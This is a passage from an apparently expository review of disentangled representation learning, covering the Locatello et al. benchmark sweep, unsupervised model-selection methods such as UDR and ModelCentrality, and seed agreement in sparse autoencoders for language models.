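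Measurement error explains little of the variation between seeds. When Locatello and colleagues computed the scores twice, each time with 10,000 labelled examples, the rankings were relatively stable. They were much less stable with 100 examples, where the FactorVAE score and the IRS gave the most consistent rankings.

### Rules of thumb and training statistics

Locatello and colleagues argue that a fair test of unsupervised learning cannot use disentanglement scores to choose models, since those scores need labels. Reporting that some setting and seed reached a high score is also not enough, because this shows that a good model exists but gives practitioners no way to find it.

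The simplest label-free strategy would be a rule of thumb, such as "use FactorVAE with γ = 40". The study tested for such a rule by comparing median scores over the 50 seeds for every method, regularization strength and data set. No method was consistently best, and no method had strengths that worked best everywhere. Even a reliable rule would not have determined which of the 50 runs with the same setting to choose.

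Statistics from training can in principle distinguish individual runs, and they require no labels. Locatello and colleagues ranked the models by reconstruction error, KL term, evidence lower bound (the quantity that an ordinary VAE maximises) and total correlation of the sampled codes, then compared these rankings with the rankings by disentanglement score. They found some correlations, but no clear pattern across data sets and scores. Using the total correlation of the means instead gave similar results. These statistics are therefore of no use for selecting a model when someone cannot tell whether they will help or mislead on a particular data set.

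The IRS was again the exception. On most data sets it correlated better with the training statistics than the other scores did, but it agrees poorly with those scores. The test covers only by-products of training, so it does not show whether a quantity designed for selection could do better.

### Transferring settings from labelled data

Someone with unlabelled photographs could also tune a model on dSprites, where the factors are known, and reuse the best setting. This works only if the same settings do well on both data sets. Locatello and colleagues found that settings' scores on dSprites correlated strongly and consistently with their scores on Color-dSprites, which contains the same shapes in the same positions. They found no comparable correlation between other pairs of data sets.

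They then measured how much a transferred setting is worth in practice:

1. Draw a seed, a disentanglement score and a data set at random.
2. Among the 36 models with that seed on that data set, find the one with the highest score, and note its method and strength.
3. Take a model with the same method and strength but a different seed, either on the same data set or on another one.
4. Compare it with a model drawn at random from the same target data set, using either the same score or another one.
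5. Count a success if the transferred setting does at least as well.

They repeated this 10,000 times. A worthless strategy would succeed about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count as successes.

| Setting judged on | 2019 study | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
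| Different data set, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The 80.7% figure required labels, because the setting was chosen using the true factors of the same data set on which the model was then judged. Only the seed was new. Even so, a random model won about one time in five, which means the chosen setting produced a run that was, on average, at about the 81st percentile of the models for that data set.

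Someone without labels would realistically be working with a new data set, where the success rate falls to 59.3%. If the transferred setting also has to do well on a score other than the one used to choose it, the rate is 54.9%, barely better than chance. The second row may be the most discouraging, because the setting was chosen using labels on the right data set, yet judging it by a different score removes more than half of its advantage over chance.

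The trial probably understates what careful transfer could achieve. It picks the setting from a single seed, so the best of the 36 models may have won by luck, whereas someone with a labelled data set could average over many seeds. The figures for new data sets also average over all pairs, and someone whose images closely resemble a labelled data set might do better, as with dSprites and Color-dSprites. But they would have to know that the resemblance is of the right kind, and choosing a better setting would not help them choose among seeds.

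Locatello and colleagues concluded that unsupervised model selection "remains an unsolved problem". In his later thesis, Locatello used the milder phrase "appears challenging in practice". The theorem had shown that no rule works for every possible data set. In the sweep, several obvious rules also failed on the standard benchmarks, even though good models existed there.

### Whether disentangled codes need fewer labels

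Selecting for disentanglement is worth the effort only if disentangled models are better for something. A common argument was that later programs would need fewer labelled examples, because each factor would be easy to find in the code. Locatello and colleagues tested this with the plainest possible downstream task, predicting each true factor from the code. They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples, and measured the average accuracy on 5,000 others. Their measure of sample efficiency was

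efficiency = accuracy with 100 examples / accuracy with 10,000 examples

Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The clearest exception was on 3D Shapes, where high MIG or DCI Disentanglement scores went with higher efficiency for the trees. The same pattern was weaker on Cars3D.

The ratio can favour a worse code. Suppose one code gives 20% accuracy with 100 examples and 22% with 10,000, while another gives 60% and 95%. The first has an efficiency of 0.91 and the second only 0.63, though the second is far more accurate at both sample sizes. Similarly, some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites looked very efficient because they were bad at every sample size. The ratio can also miss a benefit. If a disentangled code raised both accuracies by the same proportion, say a tenth, the efficiency would not change, but a user with only 100 labels would still be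 better off.

The classifier's accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants, and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but the relationship was weak or absent on other data sets such as Cars3D. Locatello and colleagues could not say whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy. Some scores may partly measure how much information the code contains, and a more informative code would help the classifier whether or not it was disentangled.

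The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that disentanglement improves sample efficiency in general, but weaker evidence about whether disentanglement is useful. Few of the models were well disentangled, and Locatello and colleagues note that better ones might behave differently. The task was also only to recover the factors, which a program can often extract from an entangled code. In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues narrowed their claim, writing that disentanglement does not necessarily improve sample efficiency, and pointed to newer work in which it seemed to help with fairness and abstract reasoning.

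### Limits of the sweep

The grid of settings was narrow in places. For the β-VAE it stopped at β = 16, far below some of the values that Higgins and colleagues and Burgess and colleagues used. Values of β from different set-ups are not directly comparable, but a method's best setting could easily lie outside the six values tried. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that particular methods might have done better with another grid. The ranking of the methods is therefore less secure than the finding about seeds, which appeared at many settings.

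On Scream-dSprites, the reconstructions lost the object's shape. A code without shape information cannot represent shape in a separate coordinate, so some models could not have disentangled every factor at any setting. SmallNORB was also hard to reconstruct. Low scores on these data sets may reflect the capacity of the shared architecture as much as the penalties. The sweep did not vary the number of layers, code size, reconstruction loss or optimiser.

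The images were nearly all synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values were equally common and no hidden influences connecting them. Photographs rarely meet these conditions, and Träuble and colleagues later found that the same six methods are more likely to mix factors that are correlated. The sweep also fixed the architecture and optimiser, which anyone working with new data would have to choose, so Locatello and colleagues expect selection to be harder in practice than in their tests.

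## What a selected representation should be good for

Every disentanglement score in the sweep by Locatello and colleagues compares a model's code with a fixed list of factors. A rule that finds high-scoring models is therefore worth having only if the list is right or a high score makes the representation more useful, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

### More than one correct list of factors

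People tend to describe colours by hue and saturation, while a screen mixes them from red, green and blue light. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* names several more colour systems and treats them all as equally valid. It objects that disentanglement scores are based on only one, so a model that learns a different system scores lower.

Suppose each picture shows an object in one of six colours: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue or magenta. One model encodes hue in a single coordinate. Another uses three coordinates, which record whether the red, green and blue lights are on (yellow is red plus green). Each light is on for three of the six colours, so each of these coordinates carries 1 bit about the hue. If the list of factors includes hue, the second model gets a MIG of zero for it because its most informative coordinates are tied, even though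 the three together determine the hue exactly. If the list has the three lights instead, the first model's hue coordinate gets a DCI Disentanglement score of zero because it matters equally for all three lights.

3D Shapes describes the colours of the floor, wall and object by hue, so this choice affects three of its six factors. The objection also goes further than the impossibility theorem, because colour may have no single true list of factors to find.

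### A definition based on transformations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, had already proposed a way around this. They start from transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. In their example, an object moves around a grid and steps through a circle of colours, and an object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. The possible transformations form a group G, which means that any two of them combine into another and each can be undone. This group is a product of three smaller ones, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes:

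G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c

Let f(w) be the code for a picture of the world in state w. The representation is disentangled with respect to this product if the transformations can also act on codes in such a way that

g · f(w) = f(g · w) for every g and w,

and if the code splits into three parts, each of which changes only under its own group. The equation means that moving the object and then encoding the picture gives the same result as encoding the picture first and then applying the matching change to the code.

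Each part may have several coordinates, in any basis, so the colour part can use either hue or red, green and blue. The definition also settles the earlier dispute over cyclic factors. One of the codes that Higgins and colleagues give for the grid stores the column x, out of N columns, as

(cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N)

A step to the right then rotates this pair by a fixed angle. Under this definition the code counts as disentangled, despite its low MIG. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that if moves must act linearly on the code, the two positions need at least four coordinates. The definition also rules out codes that give each of a solid object's three rotation axes its own part, because the result of rotating about different axes depends on the order.

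A group can often be split into a product in several ways, and the definition does not determine which one to use. Suppose the grid has as many columns as there are colours. "Move right" and "move right and change colour" then generate the same group as "move right" and "change colour". A code is disentangled with respect to this other product if one part stores the colour and the other stores the column minus the colour, counting around the circle. Higgins and colleagues consider such mixtures unnatural. They assume the structure of the world favours a natural product and leave finding it to later work, but suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the world.

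Even with the right group, a learner cannot work out how the group's members act from still pictures alone. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compare a world where an object's colour goes from red to green to blue with one where it goes from red to blue to green. Both produce the same still pictures, so a learner needs records that each contain a picture, an action and the next picture.

The definition therefore requires choosing transformations instead of factors. One way to choose them is to ask what the representation will be used for.

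### Reasoning puzzles

In the sweep, disentanglement brought no general gain in sample efficiency when the task was simply to read off the factors. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reported a different result on a harder task, solving puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a kind of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, to be chosen from six candidates. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant, and the right answer continues this pattern.

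They trained the usual six regularised VAEs on modified versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes, using six settings and five seeds for each model on each dataset, for a total of 360 encoders. For each encoder, they trained ten networks to solve the puzzles from its codes, 3,600 in all. Each network trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new puzzles per step. The networks reached an average accuracy of about 80% on dSprites and 90% on 3D Shapes, compared with 17% for guessing.

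During the first 20,000 steps, the encoders' FactorVAE and β-VAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles. DCI Disentanglement correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. By the end of training, the disentanglement scores no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it much better. So the amount of information in the code came to matter more than how it was arranged. Among the better half of the models, though, lower reconstruction error made little difference.

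"Few samples" is relative here, since 20,000 steps already use 640,000 puzzles. The result also follows partly from the task's design, because the puzzle rules refer to the same factors as the scores. Puzzles about the amount of red in each picture might have favoured different encoders. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on 3D Shapes with encoders trained on pairs of pictures, and again found a benefit only at small sample sizes.

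### Fairness

A prediction can depend on a property that should not affect it, even if the property is independent of the right answer. Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of hearts and ellipses, in two sizes, and small hearts are easy to mistake for ellipses. A classifier might predict "ellipse" for 60% of the small shapes and 50% of the large ones. Its overall rate is 55%, and the rate for each size differs from that by 5 percentage points.

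Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, measure this as

unfairness = (1/|S|) Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s))

where ŷ is the prediction, s is a value of the sensitive factor and |S| is the number of such values. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the example, the unfairness is 0.05. They took the 12,600 models from the sweep and, for each one, used every possible pair of factors as target and sensitive factor. Boosted trees learned to predict the target from the code with 10,000 labelled examples and never received the sensitive factor.

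The unfairness of some representations reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven data sets. Higher disentanglement correlated with lower unfairness on every data set for all scores except Modularity, and the correlation was strongest for DCI Disentanglement. But disentangled representations also tended to give more accurate predictions, and accurate predictions were fairer. To separate the two effects, Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. The correlations became weaker but mostly remained. They disappeared for four of the six scores on SmallNORB, including MIG and DCI Disentanglement, and for three on 3D Shapes. Accuracy therefore explains part of the apparent benefit of disentanglement, but probably not all of it.

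Locatello and colleagues also tried accuracy as a selection rule. Among models with the same seed on the same data set, they picked the one that predicted the target most accurately. Its predictions were fairer than a randomly chosen model's 84.2% of the time. This rule needs labels for the target, but it needs no labels for the sensitive factor and no disentanglement score. They warn that the rule is not guaranteed to work, and that all these correlations depend on which models the comparison includes.

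### Unfamiliar images

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested whether a predictor keeps working when the images change. Their data set contains a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, which vary in seven factors, and 1,809 photographs of the real robot. The factors are partly correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs that differ in one factor. Only models trained on pairs fully separated the factors, and 29% of them had a DCI Disentanglement score above 0.99.

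In the first group of tests, the encoder had already seen all the colours, but the predictor had not. For example, the predictor learned to predict the factors from images of red cubes and was then tested on seven other colours. More disentangled codes gave lower errors, with a strong correlation for boosted trees and a mild one for neural networks. This is to be expected, because each split in a tree uses a single coordinate, whereas a neural network can learn to undo a mixture. The most disentangled models were also the ones trained on pairs, so the extra information in the pairs may account for some of their advantage.

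When the cube had a colour the encoder had never seen, the correlation was weaker, and on the real photographs it was minor at best. Adding noise to the training images helped significantly in both cases, but made no difference when the encoder was tested on images like those it was trained on. Someone choosing an encoder for a real robot would therefore have learned more from whether it was trained with noise than from its disentanglement score.

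Transfer between two artificial data sets seems easier. In *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024), codes learned on one set usually still identified the factors it shared with another, except orientation. An encoder trained on Color-dSprites could identify the floor and wall colours of 3D Shapes without further training, even from a single coordinate.

### New combinations of familiar factors

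Researchers often hoped that a model with separate coordinates for shape and position could handle a square on the right after seeing squares only on the left. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing pictures from dSprites and 3D Shapes before training VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs. In the easiest condition for dSprites, they divided each factor's values into three ranges and removed one of the 243 combinations, which contained small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain rotations. In the middle condition they removed all pictures with squares in the right half, and in the hardest, all pictures with any shape there.

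All the models could reconstruct the missing pictures in the easiest condition, but none could in the other two, however disentangled they were. When squares were missing on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, and disentangled ones drew a different shape they had seen there.

Montero and colleagues then gave a decoder the true factor values instead of a learned code, and it failed in the same way. Better selection would not have solved this problem, because the decoder could not have drawn the missing squares even with a perfect encoder.

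They also tried a recombination task, in which the model receives two pictures and an instruction, such as to redraw the first with the shape from the second. The model learned highly disentangled codes, but the pattern of failures was the same. The error in the table is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

| Removed from training | Disentanglement | Error on training pictures | Error on new pictures |
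|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| Every picture with a certain combination of some factors | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| Part of one factor's range | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

Träuble and colleagues' models did reconstruct some unseen combinations of size and orientation, so the failure is not universal. But *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) cites a comparison of 17 learning approaches that also contradicts the idea that disentanglement brings this kind of generalisation, and *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) concludes that the early positive results were not robust. Liang, Qian and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. They study a very simple case, in which a network receives separate x and y coordinates and must draw a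 blurred spot at that position.

### Separated or complete

Suppose we are choosing between two encoders for dSprites. Encoder A gives shape, size, horizontal position and vertical position one coordinate each but does not encode rotation. Encoder B encodes all five factors but mixes them in every coordinate.

A would score higher than B on most disentanglement metrics. Its MIG could be as high as 0.8, with 1 for four factors and 0 for the fifth, while B's would be far lower. A could even get 100% on the β-VAE score, like the model in Kim and Mnih's example. Only a separate measure of informativeness, such as the one Eastwood and Williams report, would show that A is missing the fifth factor.

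| Purpose | Better encoder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the shape, with boosted trees and few labels | A | One coordinate is enough |
| Telling a robot gripper how the object is turned | B | A has no information about rotation |
| Naming the shape in a way that cannot depend on rotation | A | No prediction from its code can depend on rotation |
| Storing pictures so that a decoder can rebuild them | B | A's decoder would have to guess the rotation |

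The number of labels can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the task is to predict all five factors, and a predictor using A gets 95% accuracy on four of them with 100 labelled pictures. It has to guess rotation from 40 values and is right 2.5% of the time. Its average accuracy is therefore 76.5%, and more labels can hardly raise it. If a predictor using B averages 40% with 100 labels and 90% with 10,000, A is better with 100 labels and B with 10,000.

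The fairness measure needs similar care. If the target is rotation and the sensitive factor is size, a predictor that ignores A's code and always gives the same answer has zero unfairness but is useless for predicting rotation.

A selection rule that uses only the pictures and the two encoders cannot pick the better encoder for every one of these purposes. Anyone who proposes a rule has to state what the representation is for, including which factors it must contain and how many labels the downstream task will have.

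## Selecting disentangled models without labels

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, by Duan and colleagues at DeepMind, requires each coordinate to encode a single factor but allows a code to leave some factors out. Its selection rule, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), needs only the pictures and a collection of trained VAEs. The rule assumes that disentangled representations are all alike, while every entangled one is entangled in its own way, a claim adapted from the first line of *Anna Karenina*. If that is true, a model that agrees with models trained from other seeds is probably disentangled.

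### How UDR works

1. Train models with several hyperparameter settings and several seeds per setting.
2. For each model, draw P others with the same setting and different seeds.
3. Compare the model with each of the others, coordinate by coordinate, and give each pair a score.
4. Take the median of the P scores.

In step 3, both models encode the same pictures, and a table R compares their coordinates, with a row for each coordinate of the first model and a column for each coordinate of the second. Each entry is either the rank correlation between the two coordinates or the weight that one gets when a Lasso regression, a linear regression that shrinks weights towards zero, predicts the other. Duan and colleagues found that the Lasso version worked slightly better. They take absolute values because a position coordinate may increase from left to right in one model and from right to left in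 the other.

The score is high if every row and every column has one large entry and nothing else:

score = (1 / (d₁ + d₂)) × [Σ over rows (max² / sum) + Σ over columns (max² / sum)]

Here "max" is the largest entry in the row or column and "sum" is the total of its entries. Only informative coordinates (those with a KL term above 0.01) count, and d₁ and d₂ are the number of informative coordinates in the first and second model.

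Suppose two models have two coordinates each, and their similarity matrix has entries of 0.9 and 0.8 for the matching pairs and 0.1 for the other two. The first row contributes 0.81 / 1.0 = 0.81 and the second 0.64 / 0.9 ≈ 0.71. The columns contribute the same amounts, so the score is (0.81 + 0.71 + 0.81 + 0.71) / 4 ≈ 0.76. If all four entries are 0.6, each row and column contributes 0.36 / 1.2 = 0.30, and the score is 0.30.

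If two codes differ by a 45-degree rotation, every entry is about 0.71 and the score is 0.35. Many standard tools for comparing networks, such as canonical correlation analysis, are useless for this purpose because they ignore rotations and would rate the two codes as identical.

### Tests against labelled scores

Duan and colleagues reused 5,400 models from the sweep by Locatello and colleagues, which covered six methods, six settings and 50 seeds on each of three data sets. The third data set, of rendered cars, lacks a full set of labels, so they judged its models by eye. On the other two, dSprites and 3D Shapes, they compared UDR's ranking with four supervised scores. The average rank correlation was 0.54 when they compared models within a single setting, and 0.60 when they compared models across all settings with ten seeds per setting. UDR correlated with the supervised scores almost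 as strongly as those scores correlated with one another, which was 0.67 on average.

A rank correlation of 0.60 is useful but far from decisive. If both scores were normally distributed, UDR would pick the better of two randomly chosen models about 71% of the time. A typical supervised score would do so about 74% of the time, with another supervised score used to determine which model is better. The model ranked highest by UDR out of 60 would beat about 86% of the pool on average. That compares well with the earlier trial, in which a setting chosen with labels and run with a new seed beat a random model 81% of the time, though that trial covered more data sets.

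A few comparisons per model are enough for UDR to rank models roughly. For β-VAEs on dSprites, UDR's correlation with the β-VAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45.

UDR also predicted performance on two later tasks. Its correlation with the fairness of predictions was 0.8, compared with an average of 0.72 for the supervised scores. In the other task, COBRA, a reinforcement-learning agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, had to sort objects into clusters. UDR correlated at 0.56 with how quickly the agent learned. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the encoder UDR ranked highest than with the lowest-ranked one.

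### Limits that come from comparing runs

A model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Duan and colleagues call this the herd effect. If one run in a sweep disentangles the factors and all the others fail, the successful run gets a low score because no other run learned a similar representation. Comparisons within one setting also pull each run's score towards the average for that setting. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing runs within each setting to choose a setting, and across all settings to choose a run.

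UDR can also give high scores to models that drop factors. Suppose one model encodes horizontal and vertical position, and another encodes both of these and size. The size coordinate has no match in the first model, so the pair scores at most 4/5 = 0.8, whereas two models that both miss size can score 1. VAEs with strong regularisation often drop the same weak factors, so they can agree very well. Encoder A from the dSprites example, which does not encode rotation, would do well under UDR. Duan and colleagues suggest choosing the best model for each number of informative coordinates. This helps, but somebody still has to decide how many factors the code should contain.

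The method takes a lot of compute because each model must be compared with others trained with the same settings but different seeds. Five comparisons per model require at least six seeds per setting, so six settings require at least 36 models. At the sweep's rate of 1.75 hours per model, 36 models take about 63 hours on one processor.

### Whether good models agree and bad ones differ

Duan and colleagues base the first half of the Tolstoy claim on work by Rolínek and colleagues on the alignment of VAEs with local principal components. They say that on a "non-adversarial" data set, a VAE will probably learn the same disentangled representation each time it is trained, apart from the order and signs of its coordinates. Someone without labels would have no obvious way to check that a data set is non-adversarial, because the images that Zietlow and colleagues altered to mislead VAEs differed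 only faintly from the originals.

The second half has weaker support. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory about what networks learn internally, and cite experiments in which networks trained on the same task learned different hidden representations. These experiments show that bad runs can differ, but bad runs may also agree.

Agreement between seeds is evidence that the runs share a strong bias, which makes the result statistically identifiable in Nelson and colleagues' sense, but it does not show whether that bias matches the factors. In the earlier example, a dot moves by independent amounts, a and b, along two axes 60 degrees apart. If a and b each have variance 1, the dot's positions vary most along the line midway between the axes, with variance 1.5, and least at right angles to it, with variance 0.5. The first principal component is therefore proportional to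 a + b and the second to a − b, so each mixes the two factors.

A linear β-VAE trained on the positions should settle on these two components from almost any seed. In Rolínek and colleagues' experiment with a stretched square, the runs already lined up well when one side was 50% longer, and here the spread is 73% larger in one direction than in the other. The runs would agree almost perfectly and get UDR scores near 1, but their MIG would be 0 because each coordinate is equally informative about a and b. If one unusual run output a and b separately, each of its coordinates would have a similarity of 0.71 to every coordinate of the other runs, so its UDR score would be 0.35, the lowest of all the runs.

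Something similar happens with real benchmark models. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing information content of representation spaces for disentanglement with VAE ensembles*, examined 50 β-VAEs that Locatello and colleagues had trained on Cars3D with β = 16. The runs divided the information about the cars very consistently, but the pieces did not match the factors. One recurring kind of coordinate combined information about all three labelled factors. Another mixed the direction the car faces with its colour. The car's identity was split into the same fragments each time.

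Zietlow and colleagues' entangled runs on 3D Shapes also resembled one another. UDR takes a median, so the result depends on which group is larger. Suppose 30 of 50 runs share one entangled solution and 20 share the disentangled one. Pairs within a group score 1, and pairs across groups score 0.35. An entangled run matches 29 of the 49 other runs, so its median is 1, while a disentangled run matches only 19, so its median is 0.35.

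The white dot images pose the opposite problem, because the runs do not agree at all. In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) trained 50 Gaussian VAEs on pictures of a circle that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The best, fifth-best and tenth-best runs by MIG all had rotated axes. UDR would rightly give such runs low scores, but there would be no good model to select.

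The best explanation for UDR's success on dSprites and 3D Shapes is therefore that VAE latent variables often align with the factors of those data sets. UDR can find the runs in which the usual bias shaped the representation, whether or not that bias suits the data.

### Other measures of agreement

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, start from the same premise but compare models differently. They work mainly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to turn codes into pictures that a second network, trained to detect generated pictures, will classify as real. Their version, InfoGAN-CR, also has an encoder that recovers codes from pictures.

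To compare two models, the ModelCentrality method generates pictures with the first, encodes them with the second, and computes the FactorVAE score as if the first model's codes were the true factors. It then swaps the roles and averages the two results. A model's ModelCentrality score is its average similarity to all the others, and the method selects the model with the highest score.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on dSprites, with 76 InfoGAN-CR models from a grid of settings and with a set of FactorVAE models. The table shows the supervised scores of the selected models.

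| Models | Selection rule | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-CR | UDR (Lasso) | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| InfoGAN-CR | UDR (rank correlation) | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| InfoGAN-CR | ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| FactorVAE | UDR (Lasso) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| FactorVAE | UDR (rank correlation) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| FactorVAE | ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

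ModelCentrality did clearly better than UDR on the GANs, where UDR's scores were almost uncorrelated with the supervised scores. On the FactorVAE models the difference was small, and UDR's choices had the higher MIG. Lin and colleagues blame UDR's linear regression, which can miss a curved relationship between two good codes and does not handle discrete codes. Duan and colleagues designed UDR for VAEs and warned that its assumptions might not hold for other models.

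InfoGAN-CR with settings tuned on labels averaged a FactorVAE score of 0.88, so the label-free choice looks better than the supervised one. Lin and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because ModelCentrality selected a single model, while the supervised score is an average over runs with the chosen settings. ModelCentrality also fails when most runs in the pool share a mistake, because the most central model then makes that mistake too.

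Murphy and colleagues replace correlation with a measure of shared information. Suppose an object's hue runs around a circle from 0 to 1. One model stores the hue h, and another stores h + 0.5, wrapping back to 0 at 1. Each coordinate determines the other exactly, but their correlation is only −0.5.

Murphy and colleagues start with how well a coordinate distinguishes pictures. The encoder gives each picture a cloud of possible codes, and the overlap between two clouds is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical clouds and close to 0 for well-separated ones. For two normal clouds with the same σ, whose means lie a distance Δ apart, it is

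exp(−Δ² / 8σ²)

Two pictures whose means are 2σ apart have an overlap of 0.61, and at 6σ the overlap is 0.01. A table of overlaps for a sample of pictures serves as the coordinate's fingerprint, from which one can estimate how much information it carries. Multiplying two fingerprints entry by entry gives the fingerprint of both coordinates together. The similarity of coordinates U and V is then

(I(U) + I(V) − I(U, V)) / normaliser

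where I is information about the picture and the normaliser makes two identical coordinates score 1. If U and V carry the same bit, the numerator is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If they carry unrelated bits, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

When Murphy and colleagues used this measure in UDR, they got broadly the same results, with clearer separation between hyperparameter settings. They do not report the new version's rank correlations with supervised scores. They found it more informative to look for coordinates that recur across runs than to rank whole models. On dSprites with β = 4, 50 β-VAEs had a total of 383 informative coordinates, and the only clear group encoded size. At higher β, groups for horizontal and vertical position also appeared. Looking for recurring coordinates is also how they found the consistent mixtures on Cars3D. A better measure of agreement can therefore reveal a mistake that models share,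 but someone still has to recognise that it is a mistake.

### Agreement during training

In *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022) compare how models learn. They expect a setting that encourages disentanglement to produce similar training histories across seeds.

They feed the same pictures through each model and record the activity of the decoder's hidden units after every epoch. They then compute how similar this activity is across pictures at each epoch, and how much the activity for each picture changes between epochs. They place all the runs of one setting on a common map and measure the distance between each pair of runs with the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test of whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. The setting's score is the average of these distances, and lower is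 better.

On dSprites, with five values of β and five code sizes, the ranking of settings correlated with MIG at 0.60 for five seeds per setting, 0.65 for ten and 0.69 for 25. With 25 seeds, its correlations with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were 0.61 and 0.60. Its correlation with unfairness had a magnitude of 0.72, within the range of 0.66 to 0.80 for the supervised scores. Its correlation with the learning speed of a reinforcement-learning agent had a magnitude of 0.59, slightly above those of the supervised scores.

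These figures look a little better than UDR's, but they are for a different task. Holtz and colleagues average the supervised scores over all the runs of a setting before comparing, which removes the variation between seeds. Their method can suggest a setting but not a particular run. They tested the ranking only on dSprites, where the most stable models had four coordinates. They describe four as the true number of factors, but there are five if horizontal and vertical position count separately, so this measure of agreement may also favour codes that leave out a factor.

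### A score for a single run

A score that needs only one model would avoid both the herd effect and the need to train extra seeds. Friede and colleagues found one for a VAE in which each coordinate takes one of m ordered categories. They place the categories at equal steps between 0 and 1, so the codes form a grid. A diagonal neighbour on the grid is at least √2 times as far away as a neighbour along an axis, which biases the model towards the axes.

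Training needs smooth changes, so during training each coordinate is a weighted mixture of categories, which should approach a single category over time. In some runs the coordinates stay mixed, and the resulting models tend to be less disentangled. Friede and colleagues therefore round every coordinate to its most likely category and measure how much the model's loss changes. They call this change the straight-through gap, and it is zero if the code is already fully discrete.

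They kept the runs with the smallest gap. The table compares their MIG with the median for FactorDVAE, the discrete version of FactorVAE.

| Data set | Median MIG | MIG after selection |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.217 | 0.395 |
| Color-dSprites | 0.155 | 0.200 |
| SmallNORB | 0.232 | 0.227 |
| Cars3D | 0.149 | 0.191 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| MPI3D | 0.305 | 0.323 |

Selection improved MIG by 22% on average, but much of the improvement came from dSprites, and the selected models were slightly worse than the median on two data sets. Friede and colleagues concede that the gap does not correlate strongly with disentanglement scores.

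The gap mainly detects runs in which training did not make the codes fully discrete. It cannot detect a bad match between the code and the factors. Suppose two factors have four values each, so that a 4 × 4 grid has one cell for every combination. Shuffling the 16 combinations among the cells leaves every code fully discrete and the gap at zero, but each coordinate may then depend on both factors.

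### Seed agreement in sparse autoencoders

Researchers now face the same selection problem when they study language models. A language model computes a long vector of activations for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild this vector as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature is a direction in activation space. Researchers hope that each one stands for a concept, but no list of the true concepts exists to check the features against.

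In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) use a form of UDR to tune a related model. Their autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations for two texts, such as an English word and its French translation. For each setting, they train the model with five seeds and compare all ten pairs of runs. For each pair, they match the coordinates one to one and average the absolute correlations between them to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The setting's score is the median MCC over the ten pairs.

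Joshi and colleagues used this score to set the learning rate and the limit on sparsity, considering only settings that reconstructed the activations well. The best limit was 0.1 for word pairs that differed only in language, and 0.2 for pairs that could differ in language, gender or both. Settings with more agreement between seeds typically had a higher MCC with the labelled concepts, though they plotted this for only two small data sets and gave no correlation. They did not use agreement to choose a run, and say there seems to be no unsupervised way to tell good seeds from bad ones.

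Ordinary SAEs often learn different features when trained with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful breakdown of the activations but should not count as a full list of the features the model uses.

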